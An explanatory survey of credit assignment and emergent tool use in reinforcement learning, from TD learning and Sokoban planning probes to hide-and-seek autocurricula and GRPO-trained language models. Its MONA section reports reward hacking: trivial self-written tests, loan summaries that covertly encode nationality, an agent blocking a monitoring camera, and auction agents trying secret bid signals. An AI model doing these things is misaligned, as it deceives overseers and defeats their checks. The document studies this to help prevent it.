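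Discounting keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends and favours quick solutions, but it also makes distant rewards count for little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full value. At 600 steps, the length of the arm's longest trials, it counts for about 0.2%. Raising the factor to 0.999 increases the value at 300 steps to 74%, but each return then depends on many more of the later actions, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

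### Value spreads backwards

A single return depends partly on luck, so many methods also estimate the average. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. Temporal-difference learning updates this estimate after every step, without waiting for the trial to end:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it leads to, and α is the learning rate, which scales the correction. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state.

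The table shows how the values in the three-step task change over trials with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. All values start at zero, and for simplicity every trial succeeds.

| Successful trials so far | Value with no tool | Value with one tool | Value with both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
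| Limit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

In the first trial, both pickups lead to states with a value of zero, so only the final step changes a value. In the second trial, the second pickup leads to a state worth 0.5, and some of that value moves back one step. In the third, some value reaches the start. In the fourth, picking up the first tool produces an error of 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.10, or about +0.30, even if the arm then misses the target.

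When the scoring rule gives no reward for a step, such as a pickup, the temporal-difference error is γV(s′) − V(s). This is the safe shaping reward with the value function as its potential. Designers who shape a reward have to guess which states are promising, but here the learner estimates this from its own successes.

### Changing the policy

Value estimates don't choose actions, so the training method must also change the policy. A policy gradient method changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

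(gₜ − v(hₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The term π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, given everything the agent had observed so far. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The bracket is the difference between the estimated return gₜ and the value the network predicted. The update makes the action more likely if the estimated return was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

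For example, suppose the arm takes a tool with a probability of 1% and otherwise ignores it. On one attempt it takes the tool and receives a return of 0.81, when the predicted value was 0. If each option has one adjustable weight, the weights are converted to probabilities with the usual exponential formula (softmax), and the learning rate is 1, a single update raises the probability of taking the tool from 1% to about 5%.

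If gₜ is the full return, a single success credits the first pickup without waiting for value to spread backwards. But it also credits every pointless movement in the trial. These errors tend to cancel over many trials, because pointless movements also occur in failures. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a language model for scientific work, similarly reports that rewarding only the outcome can reinforce malformed outputs and repeated tool calls when a session succeeds despite them. The model's developers therefore penalize the individual messages that contain such errors.

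### Waiting for the first success

None of these methods can assign credit for a success that has never happened. Suppose a task requires ten choices in a row, each among four actions, and only one sequence works. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million trials. With 20 choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion.

The odds improve when many sequences work or when some versions of the task are easy. Guez and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than agents trained on larger sets did. This is surprising because a small set should be easier to memorise. Guez and colleagues think that a larger set contains enough easy levels to form a natural curriculum, much as near targets gave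 the arm a start.

### Bonuses for exploring and for influence

An exploration bonus gives the agent a reward to learn from before its first success. A simple version rewards the agent for entering a state and shrinks with each visit to that state. The curiosity module in the trap-tube experiments instead rewarded the agent for events it predicted badly.

Empowerment is a measure of how much influence an agent has over its surroundings. Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, in *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to particular objects. In a world without randomness, their measure for a tool and an object is

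E = log₂(number of different states the object could be in after h actions with the tool)

If an agent can chop down a tree or leave it standing, the tree has two possible states and E is 1 bit. A tin opener can't affect the tree, so its E is zero. The agent's reward in each state is the ordinary reward plus βE, where β is a small constant.

The experiments used small grid worlds and compared PPO with and without the bonus. In the first experiment, an agent earned a point for chopping down a tree and could choose from an axe, a pickaxe, a tin opener and a key. Before the agent had the axe, the bonus was zero everywhere except the axe's cell, the only cell from which it could reach and chop the tree within eight actions. Once it had the axe, the bonus moved to the cells next to the tree. Over ten runs, the agent with the bonus learned faster.

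A second task gave one point for destroying a boulder and another for destroying a door. A wand could destroy both, and from the best cells the agent could reach any of the four combinations of intact and destroyed in six actions, which makes 2 bits. Plain PPO often stalled, for instance after learning to destroy only one of the two objects. In the third task, the agent had to get through a locked door before it could push a boulder to a goal. The bonus led to faster learning and better final performance there too.

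These bonuses came close to rewarding the pickup directly. Rasheed and colleagues specified which objects mattered and calculated the bonus from the exact rules of the world. In the second task, they chose the number of actions h so that the bonus would peak at the wand. The results are good evidence that such a bonus helps with exploration, but not that tool use appears without reward for intermediate steps. The researchers did not compare it with curiosity or novelty bonuses, which might have worked as well. Their suggestion that a similar drive helped tool use evolve in animals is speculation.

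A bonus can also give the agent a reason to put off the task, because an agent standing beside the tree with an axe collects it at every step. In the first experiment β was 0.0009. If the discount factor were 0.99, waiting there forever would be worth 0.0009 ÷ 0.01, or 0.09, far less than the one point for chopping. With a β above 0.01, waiting would be worth more than chopping.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a real case of such competition, in a model that edits video with software tools. When the model was rewarded for the quality of each step as well as the outcome, 44.1% of its attempts hit a limit before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3% when it was rewarded for the outcome alone. Late in training, the model rewarded for its steps kept calling tools to gather evidence and often failed to commit to an answer.

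Fading out the step reward early in training worked better. The average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. On another type, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141 rather than 0.050. Step rewards may therefore be most useful for reaching early successes, after which the outcome reward can guide training.

### Learning to plan without a planner

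If an action's value depends on what follows, working out the consequences before acting may help. Some systems do this with a separate model of the environment and a search program. Guez and colleagues asked whether training could produce planning in a model-free agent, which has neither.

Sokoban is a good test because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck there permanently. The agent's three-layer recurrent network ran three times per move and kept information between moves. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels with four boxes. An agent with a built-in way of simulating future moves solved 84% under the same conditions. On levels with seven boxes, more than it had trained on, the recurrent agent's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

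The agent also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. An agent that always made the same move on a given board would gain nothing from the delay.

The agent earned 10 points for completing a level, but it also earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, and lost 0.01 for every step. Apart from discounting, the points for boxes resemble safe shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. Unlike in safe shaping, an agent that ran out of time kept its points for those boxes, so it had a reason to place boxes even in levels it could not finish. No part of the reward depended on thinking ahead, so planning would still be an instrumental skill here.

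Better scores after a pause don't prove that the network contains a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one inside a similar agent. They counted an agent as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated their consequences, and its plans affected what it did.

The researchers first trained linear probes, classifiers that multiply a network's internal activity by weights and add up the results, to predict the agent's future moves. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only 32 numbers, the activity at the matching position in one layer, and had 160 weights. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network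 had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own moves.

The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In others, a longer route replaced a short one that was blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate at predicting what it later did.

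Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these routes by changing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probes' weights to the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. They counted the change as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

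| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, using random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The trained probes worked much more consistently. Because altering the decoded route altered what the agent did, this experiment provides much stronger evidence than the changes in neural activity that Reams and Choe observed around tool pickups. However, Bush and colleagues marked the short route as unused at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would stick to a plan they inserted only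 once. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans also rests largely on selected examples.

Other work on Sokoban supports the general result. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) retrained the agent and found that extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the time there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced that network's plans to individual channels of its internal state, without needing probes to combine the channels. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in a less tidy environment.

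### Removing credit from later results

If multi-step strategies depend on credit from later results, they should disappear when a training method blocks that credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested such a method at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, particularly hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. The first step of such a hack pays off only through a later one.

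MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two methods favour actions according to different sums:

- **Ordinary training:** reward for this step + expected value of everything that follows
- **MONA:** reward for this step + an overseer's approval of the step

The approval is a form of reward shaping that reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be, but it must not depend on what actually happens next. In two tasks with language models, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed credit from the second step back to the first.

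In the coding task, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first step earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. The second earned reward for passing those tests, minus a small penalty for long programs. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests, on average over ten runs of each method.

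In the other task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The designers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

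Ordinary training exceeded this limit in all five runs. The model had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively and to use that tone when making its decision. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities in the applications, its performance fell sharply. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect them.

The strategy returned when the approval again included information about later results. In one version, a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make the loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on the result. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. So the short horizon was not the only thing that had prevented the strategy.

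In a third task, which allowed longer sequences, an agent in a 4 × 4 grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the trial when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training method's horizon, the number of future steps it took into account. With good approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

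In a further test without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, even in the intended way. This is the most direct result for unrewarded skills, because it shows that useful steps disappear along with harmful ones when they earn no credit from later results or an overseer. The agents that solved the task with a one-step horizon were earning approval for the steps leading to the solution.

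Giving earlier steps credit for later results doesn't guarantee that agents will learn a multi-step strategy. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. During ordinary training they tried several ways of coordinating, including opening bids that secretly signalled how much an item was worth to them. These attempts earned higher rewards, but the agents eventually went back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a problem with the learning setup was responsible.

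With MONA, an agent can learn only those long strategies whose early steps already look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that nothing would be lost if the overseer's approval perfectly reflected the value of each action. In practice, the agent would probably miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking in a single step. It removes only the incentive that training gives for longer schemes, so a language model may still carry out a scheme it learned elsewhere.

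*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the main grid-world result from the published data and tried other sources of approval, including ones learned from examples. With learned approval, the agents never blocked the camera to push in extra boxes, but they became much worse at the task. Those runs were very short, at most 3,072 training steps, and an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to cheat by pushing in a second.

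## Competition and varied tasks as sources of pressure

In an evenly balanced game, even a beginner playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare first success, as the arm might with a target at 300 units. The game stays difficult as both sides improve, so behaviour that used to win can stop winning.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduced the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of new challenges that agents create for one another as they improve. They contrast this with a one-player game in which the player places stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. An opponent who also placed stones would stop this solution from working.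 They offer the idea as a hypothesis, and expect the challenges to become steadily more complex only under certain conditions.

Suppose a hider gains a point for each time step it is out of sight and loses a point for each step it is in view. It can run away, or it can move a box and hide behind it.

| Invented results | Time hidden if it runs | Time hidden behind the box | Gain per step from using the box |
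|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers that wander | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Seekers that chase | 20% | 90% | 1.4 points |

The reward is the same in both rows and includes no term for boxes. Moving the box becomes worth learning only because the seekers have improved. The larger gain strengthens reinforcement once the hider has moved a box usefully by chance, but it doesn't make that first useful move any more likely.

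### Creatures that compete for a cube

Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows simulated creatures from 1994 whose bodies and controllers evolved together. In one contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube. After eight simulated seconds, the first creature's fitness was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ were the two creatures' distances from the cube. A creature one unit away scored 1.5 if its opponent was three units away, and 1.8 if its opponent was nine units away. The formula therefore rewarded a creature for driving its opponent off, even if it got no closer to the cube itself.

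Some creatures pushed their opponents away, some covered the cube, and others knocked it aside with one arm and caught it with another. In some runs, two species alternated in the lead as each evolved counter-strategies to the other. In others, one species never seriously challenged its opponent. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did, so the counter-strategies came from selection over generations rather than from individuals adapting during a contest. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes later projects that reproduced or extended Sims's results on ordinary PCs.

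### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

OpenAI's hide-and-seek study did not directly reward agents for using objects. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and random walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Grabbing took a single command, so the agents didn't have to learn to grasp.

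At each step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent also lost 10 points if it went too far outside an 18-metre square. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward. The hiders came to use this preparation phase to build their shelters.

A hider that stays in view for the remaining 144 steps scores −144 whether or not it moved a box, so handling objects earns nothing by itself. But even a poor shelter raises the score by 60 points if it blocks the seekers' view for 30 steps, so hiders can improve their shelters gradually. In Avida, by contrast, programs earned nothing for a partly working EQU.

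The agents learned with PPO, using a discount factor of 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away kept about 83% of its value. But the method also multiplied later temporal-difference errors by 0.95 for each step of delay, and the two factors together reduced the direct effect of an error 96 steps later to about 0.6%. Most of the credit for moving a box early in the preparation phase therefore had to come from the value network, which could learn to predict higher reward from a half-built shelter.

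During training, the value network received the full state of the arena, including objects the agents couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues limited the network to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got beyond using ramps.

### Six stages

Baker and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds and identified six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Approximate number of games |
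|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from early in training |
| 2. Building shelters | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Using ramps | Seekers drag ramps to the shelters and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Defending against ramps | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
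| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6. Defending against surfing | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later; no figure given |

These are rough figures. In a separate test of training speed, the default model took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach stage 4.

The hiders developed their first defence against ramps soon after the seekers began to use them, probably because the hiders could already move and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. The seekers had a harder problem, since moving a ramp helped only if they put it next to the shelter and then climbed it.

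The reward alone would not have revealed these stages. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved each kind of object and how many objects they locked.

They describe the hiders as dividing their work efficiently, and each hider did often bring its own box to the building site. But teams of two and three locked only 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider. On average, each hider in a team of three locked less than half as many boxes as a hider working alone, although the limited supply of boxes and the need to build may explain some of the difference.

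### What the stages depended on

The default training batch contained 64,000 short segments of play. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach stage 4. Baker and colleagues report that training never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI states more cautiously in its own summary that these runs did not reach stage 4 in the allotted number of games, so they might have reached it with more.

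The agents also went through fewer stages when the arena varied less:

| Hiders and seekers per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
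| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps, but their table suggests more specifically that walls help. All three versions with walls produced six stages, even the one with a single agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes. The task is also harder without walls, because hiders cannot complete a shelter by closing a gap with one or two boxes. In two of the versions without walls, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields, which is simpler than building a shelter.

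Results from a smaller arena support this explanation. Its interior walls were fixed and only the doors moved, yet the agents still learned to build shelters, use ramps and defend against them. The agents could not lock the ramps there, so the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. This version also penalized agents for taking objects outside the arena, so its reward depended partly on what they did with objects.

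The designers influenced which skills appeared without rewarding those skills. Giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, or changing the minimum number of long boxes, could greatly increase the training needed.

Baker and colleagues could not always predict the result, though. In one variant, seekers earned points for collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile and trapped them there with long boxes.

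Another variant rewarded hiders for eating food while they stayed hidden. The food kept reappearing within a central square. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to enclose it after about 15 billion steps of experience. At one-fifth, they took about 45 billion. At one-quarter, they ignored the food and settled on the easier solution of building a small shelter for themselves, although enclosing the square would still have earned more.

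### Tool use or a flaw in the simulator?

Box surfing works because an agent's movement command pushes its body even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grabs it, the command moves both the agent and the box. A person standing on a crate couldn't propel it steadily across a floor by pulling on it.

Baker and colleagues describe surfing as one of the ways their agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* similarly groups the hide-and-seek case with examples of agents that broke their designers' intended constraints.

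Surfing is still tool use under the definition used here, because the box extends where the seeker can go. It is also an instrumental skill, because the seeker earns nothing until it sees a hider. Before that, it has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The movement rule is as reliable in the simulator as gravity, and the agent cannot distinguish the rules its designers intended from those they did not.

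The simulator flaw that allowed surfing limits what the experiment implies about the physical world. A robot that learned to surf in this simulator would fail on a real floor. The last two stages both depend on the flaw, because without surfing the hiders would not have needed a defence against it. The first four stages are therefore better evidence of skills that might carry over to real objects. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage, the defence against ramps, to be the final one.

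### Competition compared with curiosity

To test whether the agents could learn to use objects without an opponent, Baker and colleagues replaced the game with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, so it fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

The agents moved boxes most when the count included only the boxes' positions on the floor, and much less when it also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. With so many possible states, an agent can probably find new ones without touching a box. Another method, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, did only slightly better with the full observations.

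The designers could get curious agents to move boxes by counting how often each box position had occurred and rewarding rare ones, but this comes close to rewarding the movement directly. With hide-and-seek, they didn't have to choose which details mattered. Agents playing it also built recognisable shelters, while the curious agents moved objects without any obvious purpose.

This comparison still doesn't show how much the opponent's improvement contributed, because only the hide-and-seek agents had a game to win. A better control would train hiders against seekers that stopped learning once they could chase. If the hiders still built shelters, a competent opponent would be enough for that stage, without an autocurriculum.

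### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues then trained the agents on five new tasks, three on memory and navigation and two on building. They compared these agents with others that started from random weights or had first gone through curiosity training.

| Task | Result for agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | slightly worse than curiosity training |
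| Lock a box, then return to the start | slightly better than both alternatives |
| Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | slightly better than both alternatives |
| Place boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both alternatives |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final reward as random weights, but learned slightly more slowly |

These results come from three runs of each method, or six on the task of placing boxes on marked sites. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time".

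The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned about recognising objects and locations, but not their building skills, because they hadn't learned those separately from the rest of the game. The agents also had to protect a cylinder rather than themselves. The researchers had replaced the final layer of each network with random weights, which may have removed some of the building skill.

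Agents from stage 6 did 20% better than agents from stage 1 at locking a box and returning. On the two building tasks, though, the stage 1 agents, which had not yet begun to use tools, did about as well as agents from later stages.

The agents coped better with small changes to the original game. When Baker and colleagues added more hiders or ramps than the agents had encountered before, and gave the agents no further training, the hiders' reward declined only gradually.

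### Many games instead of one

Training on many games might help if the skills agents learn in hide-and-seek are too specific to that game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for up to three players. An agent receives a description of its goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. It earns 1 point for each time step on which the goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

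Many XLand games directly reward handling objects, so picking up a sphere there counts as a rewarded skill. Building a route to an object would be an unrewarded skill if the agent earned points only for getting near the object. Stooke and colleagues tested for this skill by putting a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although every upper floor in the training worlds had been accessible.

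In one episode, the agent first walked around and threw objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with a gadget that holds an object still for five seconds, then walked up it to the pyramid. Its estimate of future reward rose sharply once the frozen slab and the pyramid were both in view.

Stooke and colleagues think this rise suggests that the agent understood it had found a solution. They also acknowledge that throwing objects may just be a habit when the agent doesn't know what to do. In that case, the behaviour is tool discovery rather than innovation. The agent had encountered plenty of ramps in training, and it only needed to recognise one when it appeared and keep it in place, without having planned it.

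The forum post *Did they or didn't they learn tool use* questions how often the agent could use tools. It points out that DeepMind's paper lists a climbing test on which the agent earned no reward, although DeepMind's videos show several successful climbs. One participant in the discussion suggests that the agent could sometimes build one ramp but failed when it needed more. A success rate over many worlds would be more informative than the videos.

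XLand's results depended on both varied tasks and a training system that kept adjusting the mix of tasks to how well the agents were doing. When the researchers removed these adjustments, performance fell by about 65%. The adjustments thus provided some of the pressure that an improving rival provides in hide-and-seek.

Later agents played hide-and-seek better than earlier ones, even though it was not among the training games. The reported improvements were in chasing and avoiding an opponent, for example by staying on the opposite side of a raised platform, and did not include building shelters. Some of the training games had rewarded an agent for seeing another player, so hide-and-seek was partly familiar.

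On some new tasks, XLand agents could improve greatly after 100 million further training steps, or about half an hour of computing, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. This benefit from earlier training is much larger than the one OpenAI found, but the new tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that variety was the cause.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares DeepMind's later agent, AdA, with people on 30 new hand-written tasks. Both improved when they could repeat a task, and AdA's median score rose about as quickly as the human median. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the task set. These scores are good evidence that an agent can learn from a few attempts at a new task, but they don't show which object skills it used, because different methods can earn the same score.

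### Sharing tools and starting with knowledge

Other agents can also make a hard step easier. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents reached difficult achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal, more often when they shared a world. The paper attributes this to shared tools rather than to agents learning from one another. If one agent places a crafting table, another can use it without gathering the materials to make its own.

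An agent's success in a group doesn't show that it has every skill its task requires. If one agent collects coal, the group must have made a table, but that agent may never have learned to make one. To find out, a tester would have to put it in a world by itself.

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents based on a pretrained foundation model. One hider prepared the arena, then one seeker searched it. The agents received only first-person images, acted by writing short Python programs, and kept written notes on what had worked. They played in rounds of five games and began each round with the notes from earlier rounds.

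The hiders built a shelter by round 4, within about 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp by round 10, within about 50. One seeker whose jump fell short moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. OpenAI's agents needed about 25 million games to build shelters and 100 million to use ramps.

Chi and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare learning efficiency directly. OpenAI's agents started from random weights, while the new agents already had general knowledge of objects and tools. The new agents also improved by revising their notes, not by changing their weights in response to rewards. Their main difficulty was turning the model's knowledge of ramps and barriers into successful movements, rather than discovering that such objects could be useful.

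## Language models trained only on final results

Language models that learn to use software tools have the same kind of head start as the hide-and-seek agents in *AgentGarten*. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. That text includes computer programs, manuals and worked solutions in which people catch their own mistakes.

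A language model uses a tool by writing text. The prompt describes the available tools and the format for calling them. When the model writes a call in that format, such as a sum for a calculator, a separate program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. The tools stay fixed, unlike those of agents that rewrite their own code. Using a calculator is an instrumental skill if only the final answer earns a reward, although a calculator is a tool only in a loose sense, since it extends what the model can work out rather than where it can act.

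This head start makes an early success more likely. At the untrained arm's illustrative rate of one success in a million trials, the chance of at least one success in eight trials is about 0.0008%. For a language model that already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is about 8%.

### A group of eight answers

Many of these models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

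1. Give the model a question with a known answer and let it write several complete attempts. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Run any tool calls and insert the results as the model writes.
3. Score each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
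5. Change the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Skip the tokens that came from the tool.

The group's average replaces the predicted value in the policy gradient formula, so GRPO doesn't need a value network. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic problem, and only two are correct:

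| Invented attempts | Used the calculator | Score | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | no | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to +2.31 for the attempts that used the calculator and −2.31 for those that didn't. The update will therefore tend to make calculator calls more likely, although calculator use isn't part of the scoring rule. It also gives every other token in the two successful attempts the same credit, including those in any pointless remarks.

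If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each attempt's reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) used a variant called DAPO, which discards such groups and samples new ones. In that run, DAPO discarded 60.7% of the groups.

Some designers choose not to reward intermediate steps even when they could. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) trains a model to look up written descriptions of useful skills, but rewards only correct answers. The paper argues that a reward for retrieving one designated skill could stop the model from exploring others that work as well. The model still learns from examples first, in a round of supervised training.

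### Checking and backtracking

The best-known case of outcome training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it with GRPO without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The second reward did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning section.

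During training, the model's single-attempt success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps and tried different approaches. Nobody had rewarded checking or backtracking, so these were instrumental skills.

But the base model may already have had these skills. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's base model sometimes reconsidered its own reasoning before any reward training. Xu and Wang summarise the paper as arguing that this kind of training depends strongly on how well the base model already explores.

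Liu's group also found a flaw in the original GRPO formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. This can make wrong answers longer without making the model any better at checking them, so longer answers are a poor sign of better reasoning.

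Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's existing habits matter. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama rarely did, and Qwen improved far more. Llama caught up when it was first trained on examples of these habits, even if the examples reached wrong answers. Outcome reward can evidently make checking much more common and useful, but it works much better if the model already does some checking.

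### Learning to run code

In *ToRL* (2025), Xuefeng Li, Haoyang Zou and Pengfei Liu trained base mathematics models that could run Python code while solving problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. The larger of the two models solved 43.3% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, about 14 percentage points more than a model trained without code. During training, the models wrote code in more of their answers, and more of that code ran without errors. Adding a penalty for code that failed to run didn't improve the results.

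Without direct reward, the models learned to write programs that worked and led to correct answers. They did not discover the use of code on their own, since the prompt told them to combine reasoning with programs and they came from a series specialised in mathematics.

Xu and Wang studied Countdown to separate the effect of a calculator from that of reward training. Their model first learned from examples of calculator use. It then received full reward for an expression that used each number once and reached the target, less for a wrong or malformed expression, and none for calling the calculator. The table shows single-attempt success on 1,024 new problems.

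| Training | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Examples, then 100 steps of reward training | 50.6% | 56.6% |

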